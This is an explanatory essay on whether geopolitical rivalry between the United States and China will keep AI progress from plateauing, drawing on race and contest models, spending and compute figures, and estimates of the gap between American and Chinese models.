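# Will rivalry between states keep AI from reaching a plateau?

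## What does the argument say, and what would count as a plateau?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can write, program and reason across many subjects have improved quickly over the past decade. Companies in the United States build most of the leading systems, and companies in China build the closest rivals. Much of the improvement has come from spending more on computing power, data and research for each generation of systems. Nobody knows for sure how long developers can keep increasing that spending or how much further it will improve the systems.

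One common answer appeals to international politics. On this view AI progress will not reach a plateau, meaning a lasting period in which the best systems gain little or no capability, because the United States and China each fear what the other would do with a lead. Neither can afford to stop, so the money keeps flowing and the systems keep improving. The argument has no single founding text. Scientists, company heads and politicians have put forward parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

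1. Political leaders believe that AI gives a decisive military or economic advantage to whoever leads in it.
2. So no major state will stop developing AI alone.
3. Rivalry therefore keeps the inputs to AI growing: computing power, data, electricity, money and research work.
4. Growing inputs keep buying more capable systems.
5. No hard ceiling is near, that is, no limit that further spending cannot move.

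Therefore AI will not reach a plateau.

The argument's steps do not strictly follow from one another. A state can refuse to stop developing AI while keeping its spending flat, so the argument needs another reason why inputs would grow. The word "alone" also matters, because a state that would never stop by itself might stop together with its rival. The conclusion needs a date as well, since a ceiling twenty years away would undermine a forecast of continued progress to 2050 but not one to 2030.

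### Who has argued this

The mathematician Vinge (1993) made an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years. He thought every advance in automation was so valuable to competitors in war, business and even art that a law against it would merely ensure that somebody else got it first. He concluded that such machines will come if they are possible, however frightened governments are. He also described the other case, in which computer hardware might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the ever more complex design work. He called this "an end of progress", and in his account competition does nothing to prevent it.

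Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described how AI could give one state a decisive advantage. If AI became able to do AI research and progress then sped up enormously, a rival only a few months behind could end up many generations behind in technology. The leader might then be able to disarm it safely, even if it had nuclear weapons. That prospect would tempt states to pursue even very dangerous research. But the temptation depends on the speed-up being possible, so it isn't evidence that the speed-up will happen.

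The plainest recent statement of the argument about the United States and China comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He spoke to the podcast ChinaTalk after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model. If the two countries are neck and neck, he said, it makes rational sense "for both sides to keep pushing the technology forward", given its economic and military value. He allowed that truly convincing evidence that AI endangered civilisation might persuade both governments to pause, and that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. This reasoning covers the incentives to keep pushing, but not whether the pushing would work.

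In January 2026 Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* went further and called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. But he based his expectation that AI systems would keep improving on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how much a model improves as developers add computing power and other inputs. He wrote that the trend had held for a decade but that its continuation was "not certain". Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected AI to become the dominant source of national power if it reached the level that another year or two of those scaling laws would probably bring. He comes close to holding all five premises, and he supports them with two separate arguments, one from rivalry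 between states and one from scaling laws.

The belief about advantage comes mostly from American politicians. Lawfare quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that the winner of the race would gain lasting dominance became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve such dominance. The first premise could still be true, because it concerns what leaders believe, and a mistaken belief affects budgets as much as a correct one.

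A more damaging objection is that fear of a rival may not affect the budget at all. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, David Edelman said China had a real political and economic imperative to race. He saw the US case as closer to a rationalisation after the fact, and did not think it motivated most US policy. If he is right, American inputs may be growing for other reasons, and might keep growing or stop whatever China does.

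### Effort and results

Evidence about effort, meaning leaders' beliefs, their refusal to stop and the growth of inputs, can support the first three premises. It cannot establish the last two, which are about whether those inputs make AI more capable and whether a ceiling is near. Suppose documents proved that both governments would do whatever it took to stay ahead. We could then rule out lack of effort as the cause of a plateau, but we still would not know whether a model trained with ten times the computing power is any better than the one before.

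If the spenders were ordinary investors, their spending would be some evidence that gains will follow, because people who put hundreds of billions of dollars into something presumably expect a return.

Rivalry makes spending on AI a weaker sign that success is likely. A company that wants profit needs decent odds of success, but a government that fears ruin if its rival succeeds may fund a project that is unlikely to work. The more a government fears this, the less we can infer about the odds from its spending.

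Continued progress also would not by itself show that rivalry between states had caused it. Amodei estimates that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, which is reason enough for companies to keep developing it without a foreign threat.

Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of AI quickly improving itself far beyond human intelligence rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, the mechanism that Shulman and Armstrong described is much weaker. AI could still avoid a plateau, because it could improve steadily without such rapid growth.

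### How developers make a model more capable

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training.

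The first big stage is pretraining. Developers give a language model's network an immense body of text and train it to predict the next piece. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. Over a vast number of examples, the network learns grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, because these help it predict. Pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

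Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People sometimes score the attempts, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on a very large number of problems without a human marker. Developers have used such methods to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering and so need more computing power for each answer.

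Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the models that use the most has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. They also found that recent gains had come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from using more compute when the model runs. A plateau would therefore require gains from these sources to stop too, not just gains from pretraining.

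### Four ways for progress to falter

People use "plateau" for several different things, and rivalry between states bears on each of them differently.

| What happens | Would more input still buy capability? | Could rivalry prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the best systems stop improving despite more effort | Little or none | No, unless the extra effort finds a new method |
| Slowdown: the best systems improve steadily, but more slowly | Yes | In part, by making inputs grow faster |
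| Economic stall: inputs stop growing because nobody will pay for more | Yes | Yes, if governments step in and pay |
| Deliberate halt: developers or governments choose to stop or to set a cap | Yes | Yes, unless the rivals agree to halt together |

Airliner speeds climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then plateaued at about 500 knots for practical reasons. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used that history to illustrate a scenario in which AI progress stalls by 2030. It illustrated a slowdown with antibiotics, where discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s used up the easy finds. Bengio and colleagues included the OECD's scenarios in their report and considered a stall, a slowdown, continued rapid progress and acceleration all plausible.

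The OECD's stalled scenario has several possible causes, including diminishing returns from larger training runs and a sharp fall in investment. The difference matters for the argument from rivalry, because a government that fears its rival can replace a missing investor more easily than a method that no longer yields much improvement. The American company OpenAI discontinued its model GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, a small example of technical progress without enough willingness to pay for it. An economic stall would consist of many such decisions.

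Deliberate restraint became a topic of debate in 2026. Amodei called slowing untenable in January, but in September he wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to* (2026) quotes his hope that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still made the argument from rivalry, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports his warning that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

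On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This pause halts one activity at one company and is far too short to count as a plateau. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. A binding cap of that sort could produce a lasting plateau even without a technical obstacle. It would probably have to bind China as well, and the premise that no state stops alone still allows states to stop together. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

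Two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether progress is flattening if one measures it against time and the other against money. Imagine a developer that releases one model a year. The first costs $100 million to train, the second $1 billion and the third $10 billion, and each scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on some open-ended scale of ability. Capability rises in a straight line over time, so by that measure there is no plateau. But returns on spending diminish steeply, with each point costing $10 million in the first year, $100 million in the second and $1 billion in the third. If the developer spends another $10 billion on a fourth model with the same methods, and the pattern holds, that model will score no higher than the third. The argument therefore depends on inputs that keep growing, not just on large ones.

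### When a flat score is not a plateau

Unlike the imaginary scale in that example, most real measures have an upper limit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred science questions, with an agreed way of scoring the answers, and scores can't exceed 100%. By late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from chemistry to law.

Benchmark scores flatten near the top even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Researchers call this saturation. Suppose the first model has even odds of answering a typical question correctly, and each new model triples the odds, to 3 to 1, then 9, 27 and 81 to 1. The scores are 50%, 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%, so the gains shrink from 25 points to 15, then to about 6 and about 2. A few badly worded questions or errors in the answer key can flatten the scores further by putting the last points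 out of reach.

Test makers respond with harder questions, but these can be too hard to show much improvement. When FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems, appeared in 2024, the best systems solved under 2% of it. Flat benchmark scores are therefore evidence of a plateau only if models already answer some questions correctly and still have room to improve. Scores can also rise because the questions were in a model's training data and it memorized the answers.

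## Why would rivalry between states keep a technology advancing?

Rivalry could support two of the argument's premises: that no major state will unilaterally stop developing AI, and that the inputs to AI will keep growing. Political scientists and economists have described several ways in which fear of a rival drives effort. These accounts differ on how much effort to expect, and some predict that it fades.

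### Pressure to adopt

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives the broadest account. His early academic work was on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives history more than people's choices do. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that any society can ignore a new technology for a while. But if one society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war, its neighbours have to adopt it too or lose resources to that society. In the long run, the ways of life that survive are the ones that used the technology, whatever people would have preferred.

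Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for over two centuries, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns. Eventually, he says, the Japanese forgot how to make them. That lasted until 1853, when the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

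Dafoe argues that the claim works best for large societies over long periods, and that individual ideas and decisions matter more at smaller scales and over shorter periods. Geography also matters, since the sea protected Japan while the peoples of the Asian steppe had no comparable barrier. Military competition has declined in the modern era, but he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still prompt governments to act, which they can do before any warships arrive.

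The Japanese case is good evidence that rivalry spreads a technology to states that lack it, but much weaker evidence that rivalry improves the best version, because Perry's ships already existed. Japan also held out for some 200 years, so this kind of pressure could allow a plateau that lasts decades. Dafoe notes that some of the key ideas for training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing power was too expensive. If so, rivalry could have brought about modern AI sooner mainly by making computing cheaper.

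### Fear of what the other side is building

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state responds, the first feels threatened in turn, and both can end up spending more without being any safer. AI seems prone to this because, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often look identical from outside. A government that watches its rival build a huge data centre can't easily tell whether it is for office software or weapons design, so it may prepare for the worse case.

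They also stress that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A race could therefore begin by mistake. Mateusz, who wrote about decisive AI advantage for the think tank Convergence Analysis, warned that an American crash programme might provoke a Chinese one that would not otherwise have existed. He compared this to the American atomic bomb setting off the Soviet programme.

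A security dilemma can keep two states spending for a long time even if neither ever gains the advantage it wanted, which helps the argument that rivalry keeps a technology advancing. But the first outcome Mateusz considers for such a race is that it stalls or reaches a plateau.

Rivals can also respond to each other by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.

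How much safety the teams give up depends on their number, n, and their enmity, e. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. When µ = 1, two teams with the maximum enmity each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams each choose one fifth, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Two teams with half the maximum enmity both choose full safety.

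However, a team can gain only so much speed by cutting corners. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, abandoning every precaution adds just 1 to a team's score. The teams also can't choose how much to spend, so the model can't show whether rivalry makes budgets grow.

### How much would rivals spend?

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of spending in a contest. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes it and reviews later versions, many of which concern lobbying. Each rival decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Nobody gets their money back. The prize is the difference in value between winning and losing, so for a state it includes any harm it expects to suffer if its rival wins.

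Suppose two states each value winning at $100 billion and each is spending $20 billion. If one of them spends another $1 billion, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 21/41, or 51.2%. That increase is worth about $1.2 billion, more than it cost. Once each is spending $25 billion, the increase from another $1 billion is worth slightly less than $1 billion, so neither state spends more.

In general, a rival that spends x when everyone together spends X gains V·x/X − x on average, where V is the value of the prize. It stops adding money when the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of chance, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. For n equal rivals this gives a total of

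X = V(n − 1)/n.

For two rivals who value the prize at V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub>, it gives

X = V<sub>1</sub>V<sub>2</sub>/(V<sub>1</sub> + V<sub>2</sub>).

The table shows some cases in billions of dollars. In the last row, both rivals want the prize equally, but each dollar one spends counts for ten times as much as a dollar the other spends.

| Rivals | Each rival spends | Total |
|---|---|---|
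| Two, who value the prize at 100 each | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| Five, who value it at 100 each | 16 | 80 |
| Two, who value it at 100 and 10 | 8.3 and 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Two, who value it at 1,000 and 100 | 82.6 and 8.3 | 90.9 |
| Two, who value it at 100 each, one ten times as effective | 8.3 and 8.3 | 16.5 |

More rivals mean more total effort, though the total never exceeds the value of the prize. In *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, Matros (2006) proved that adding a rival raises total spending relative to the prize even if the contestants value it differently. Any one of the existing contestants may spend less when a new rival joins.

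Two rivals spend much less in total when one values the prize far more than the other. If both value it at 100, they spend 50 in total. If one values it at only 10, the total falls to about 9, because the keener rival doesn't need to spend much to beat an opponent who barely tries. One state's eagerness therefore can't keep spending high by itself. With two rivals, the total always stays below the smaller of the two values, so raising one side's value from 100 to 1,000 while the other's stays at 100 lifts total spending only from 50 to about 91. If David Edelman is right that China has a real imperative to race and the United States mostly does not, then rivalry adds less to AI spending than speeches about it suggest.

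Tullock's model can also vary how strongly spending affects the odds, by raising each rival's spending to a power, r, before calculating the shares. Two equal rivals competing for a prize worth V then spend a total of rV/2, for values of r up to 2. If the prize is worth 100, they spend 25 in total when r is 0.5 and the outcome depends heavily on luck. They spend the full 100 when r is 2 and a small lead in spending improves the odds of winning much more.

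These formulas all give a level of spending, but the argument from rivalry depends on spending growing. Two evenly matched states with a fixed prize of 100 would spend 50 and have no reason to spend more. For rivalry to keep pushing spending up, the states must come to see the prize as more valuable, face more rivals or become more evenly matched. The first could well happen with AI, since each more capable system may persuade leaders that the next one matters more. But then spending would be rising partly because of progress, and a few disappointing systems could make the prize seem less valuable.

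### Does a trailing rival give up?

Competitors in Tullock's contest all act at once, but those in a technology race can watch each other's progress and adjust. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) analysed a race in which nobody knows exactly how fast research will succeed, and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap between them closes. The follower holds back because its effort is less likely to win the prize, which economists call the discouragement effect. The leader can then ease off too, because it faces less of a threat.

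*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) models two firms that must build up a certain amount of knowledge to win a patent. In each round a firm can do no research, a little or a lot, and doing a lot costs more than three times as much as doing a little. If both firms do some research, each also learns a bit from the other. In theory, both firms do a lot of research when they are level. Once one falls two steps behind, it stops, and the leader does only a little. The worry for AI is that the leader's slowdown could bring on a plateau, because the leader builds the best systems.

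Kassab and Xie then had people play the race in a laboratory, ten times each, against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. Players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when trailing, as the theory predicts. They also invested more after a round in which they had learned something from their opponent.

Other experiments fit the discouragement effect less well. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind. *Inequality and Competitive Effort* (Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues) used Tullock contests between unequal players and found that overall effort was greatest when the players differed in ability, because the weaker ones fought back very aggressively. Drugov and Ryvkin argue on theoretical grounds that the discouragement effect isn't a general argument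 against unequal contests. So a wide gap between states might reduce effort, but not reliably. A trailing government that expects to lose its independence has a stronger reason to keep going than a player in a laboratory, because it puts a higher value on the prize.

Better evidence comes from real companies, though it concerns a different sort of competition. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by its patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, peaking where profit margins were about 5% of sales. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also looked at changes in competition that came from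 privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found the same pattern.

Their explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. Two firms with equally good technology undercut each other's prices and earn little, so each has a strong reason to innovate and pull ahead. A firm that is behind has less reason to catch up, because it would then face the same price competition. When competition is already intense, one of two level firms soon pulls ahead, so industries spend most of their time with a leader that has no need to innovate and a laggard that has little reason to. More competition then slows innovation.

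Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, reviewed the studies that followed. Some confirmed the curve, but a study of American firms found that competition reduced innovation, and a Spanish study found that competition increased it. They judge that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship between competition and innovation is positive more often than negative. The curve is not a sound basis for forecasts about states, because governments don't compete on price and no profit margin measures how fiercely the United States and China compete. The idea that close rivals push each other hardest plausibly does apply to states, and it agrees with the race models.

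### When is a competition a race?

So far this section has assumed that the winner of a race gains a lot. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned this. He argued that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but gave no country lasting dominance, and that every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a state either had them or didn't. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a slightly worse version. A true race needs a threshold beyond which the leader can't be caught, and he thought AI would have one only if it began to improve itself extremely fast. Writing before GPT-5 existed, he doubted this would happen while computing power was what limited progress.

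His point can be put in terms of Tullock's contest. Suppose an AI technology is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 90 to the country that gets it second. Getting it first is then worth only 10 more, so two equal rivals spend a total of 5, instead of the 50 they would spend if the second country got nothing.

This weakens the claim that rivalry drives AI, but it does not make a plateau more likely. Electricity, cars and computers improved enormously because people wanted to buy them, and AI could improve for the same reason. A finish line gives states a reason to race, but that reason disappears once one of them wins. Alexander grants that countries in some sense race to build better fighter jets and tanks. Each prize in that kind of rivalry is smaller, but every generation of equipment brings a new one, so it may keep a technology advancing for longer than a race to a single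 goal.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguished between people racing and racing being in their interest. She imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If the horses hold soldiers, the fastest city has made a terrible mistake, even from a selfish point of view. The distinction matters less for forecasting spending than for policy, because a government that races by mistake still pays for the chips. But a mistaken race is more likely to end, since the leaders might notice the mistake.

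### Would one large project do better?

Even if rivalry raises spending, it could slow progress by dividing researchers and money among projects that repeat each other's work. Whether it does depends on how much they repeat. Suppose two rivals spend 25 each and half of what each one does duplicates the other's work. Their combined 50 then buys 37.5 worth of distinct research. A single joint project would get further only if it spent more than 37.5, and its sponsors might not spend that much without a rival to fear. In Tullock's formula, a lone contestant has no reason to spend anything. That is too extreme for AI, but it shows how the absence of a rival can weaken the incentive to spend.

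Evidence from industry is mixed on whether competition increases innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study that found much more innovation after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, and another that found American firms innovated more while they belonged to illegal cartels, apparently because cartel profits gave them more money for research. Separate projects also help when nobody knows which method will work. If two different approaches each have an independent 30% chance of success, trying both gives a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. Secrecy between states probably leads to more duplicated work, though published research and copying make this less of a problem. Duplication could offset a good part of the extra effort that close rivals make, but probably not all of it.

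### Effort is not progress

We can't learn from these models how much capability the effort produces. In Tullock's contest, spending more raises a contestant's chance of winning. If both rivals double their spending, each still wins half the time, and the model doesn't include whether the technology improved. Kassab and Xie assume that each unit of research adds a fixed amount of knowledge. Aghion and colleagues rule out a technical plateau by assuming that each innovation multiplies a firm's productivity by the same factor and is no harder to make than the last.

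## Are the United States and China racing, and who pays for AI progress?

In theory, two rivals try hardest when they are close and both badly want to win. American leaders describe their contest with China as a close race that they badly want to win, while Chinese leaders mostly avoid such language. But companies pay for nearly all American AI development, and they are competing for customers as well as against China.

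### What the American government says and does

The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race" in July 2025. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares AI to the space race. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, the plan lists more than 90 federal actions under headings that include faster innovation and more AI infrastructure.

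On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen's report for Reuters. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that he also accepted that governments "can put guardrails" on AI.

"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said on 8 September. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him on pausing: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." That is almost exactly the premise that no major state will stop alone. But in November he announced talks with China on the dangers of advanced AI, which ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes.

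Some of the talk of a race has a domestic purpose. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that Bessent was answering Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. Companies have promoted the idea of a race too. Transformer recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Companies that want permits and light regulation have a reason to talk about China whether or not they fear it.

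Export controls are better evidence that the government means what it says, because they cost American companies sales. The United States restricts China's access to the most capable AI chips and to the machines that make them. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the head of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

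The policy has not been consistent. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, if the seller shows that American buyers won't face shortages. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* sets out these conditions. Later in the year the government tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Both versions try to preserve the American lead by holding China back, without improving the best American model.

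### What the Chinese government says and does

China's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the wider strategy. Chinese developers release open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Chinese factories use them, producing data that can improve later models. A country could do very well from this strategy with models slightly behind the best, so it creates less direct pressure to advance the frontier than a contest to build the most capable system would.

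China also wants to make its own AI chips. It began its main programmes to support chipmakers before the American export controls, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out, so the programmes are not simply a response to the controls. More recently, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites, Chinese regulators told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic chips, which are scarcer and weaker than Nvidia's. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Beijing therefore seems willing to accept slower AI progress now in return for independence from foreign chips later.

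In public, President Xi Jinping talks more about controlling AI than about winning a race. At the September summit with Trump, he said that the two countries had a responsibility to develop AI "for good" and keep it "under human control", according to the Indian magazine Business Today. He also asked that the two countries not turn their relationship into a zero-sum contest.

Chinese state media are much more combative. The Global Times called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "Cold War playbook" designed to hold China back, partly because he had also asked for tighter chip controls. Two days later the newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate meant to contain China. If officials in Beijing agree, an American slowdown would not reassure them, and they would have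 little reason to slow down too.

### Who pays?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment (long-lived purchases such as buildings, chips and power equipment) in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the recent growth is for AI, but the totals also include ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses.

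Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites Goldman Sachs projections for the largest technology companies, along with figures for private investment in AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the annualized revenue of leading AI developers in autumn 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion (five companies) | $102 billion (four companies) |
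| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| AI revenue of leading developers, yearly rate | $105 billion (two companies) | $11 billion (six companies) |

American government spending is small by comparison. In July 2026 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). At about the same time, the White House's senior science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

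The Pentagon has asked for a far larger sum, $29.5 billion, for AI supercomputers and secure data centres in the 2027 financial year. But the administration's wider defence plan relies on Congress passing a separate $350 billion bill, according to The National Law Review's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

If Congress granted the full $29.5 billion and the government spent it in a single year, together with the $5 billion for science, the total of $34.5 billion would be less than 5% of the combined spending of the government and the four companies. Adding the nearly $55 billion that the Pentagon wants for drones and other autonomous systems would raise the share to about 11%, but most of that money would buy equipment rather than better general-purpose models.

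These comparisons are rough, because the government and the companies both spend some of this money on things other than frontier development (work on the most capable models). Still, the federal government probably pays for only a few per cent of that development. Governments also buy AI services, and that money reaches developers as ordinary revenue.

China's state share is probably larger, but it is hard to calculate. Anthropic puts Beijing's support for AI and chips at "tens of billions of dollars", without giving a period, and state-backed investment funds make it difficult to separate public from private money. If the state spent $20 billion in a year on top of the companies' $102 billion, its share would be about one sixth. That would be a serious contribution, but companies would still pay for most of the work.

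### Where is the computing power?

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found shares of 75% and 15% for the largest AI supercomputers, most of which belonged to companies. By the end of 2025, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power, counting their data centres abroad.

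Chinese developers can use more than that 10%, because they also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, according to ServerNews. About 1 million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Smugglers had also brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

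In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then estimated how many chips that power could run. It estimated that Horinger had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and cost $6.4 billion.

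Chips are a bigger obstacle than electricity for Chinese data centres. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Huawei's for the same power, so a Chinese site with the same electricity supply as an American one would have only 40% of its computing power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* makes this comparison and notes that the Horinger site belongs to a state programme to build data centres in the west of the country. Comparing two sites reveals little about China's total computing power, since Chinese companies spread their chips over many places, but it shows how much harder it would be for them to put a very large training run in one place.

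### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller. It had "essentially closed" according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*, with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March.

That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Its ratings work like chess ratings. The leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win just as often as before, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%.

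Other researchers measure the gap by how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its data up to about the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress later estimated the gap at 6.5 months.

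By November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing. The best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on another combined index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. A recent change in the index's method had lowered the Chinese scores slightly. The article also reports estimates that the gap could grow to about nine months, from between three and six, as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips.

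These measures can all be right, because two models may both answer everyday questions well enough that people barely prefer one to the other, while only the stronger one can do long, difficult tasks. The Arena comparison also dates from March, before the latest American releases. The harder tests matter more for judging the frontier of capability, and on those China was probably six to nine months behind the United States in late 2026.

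The American lead is surprisingly small given how much more computing power the United States has. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. The institute attributes the smaller lead to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that Chinese developers make up roughly half of the 13 months this way. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously.

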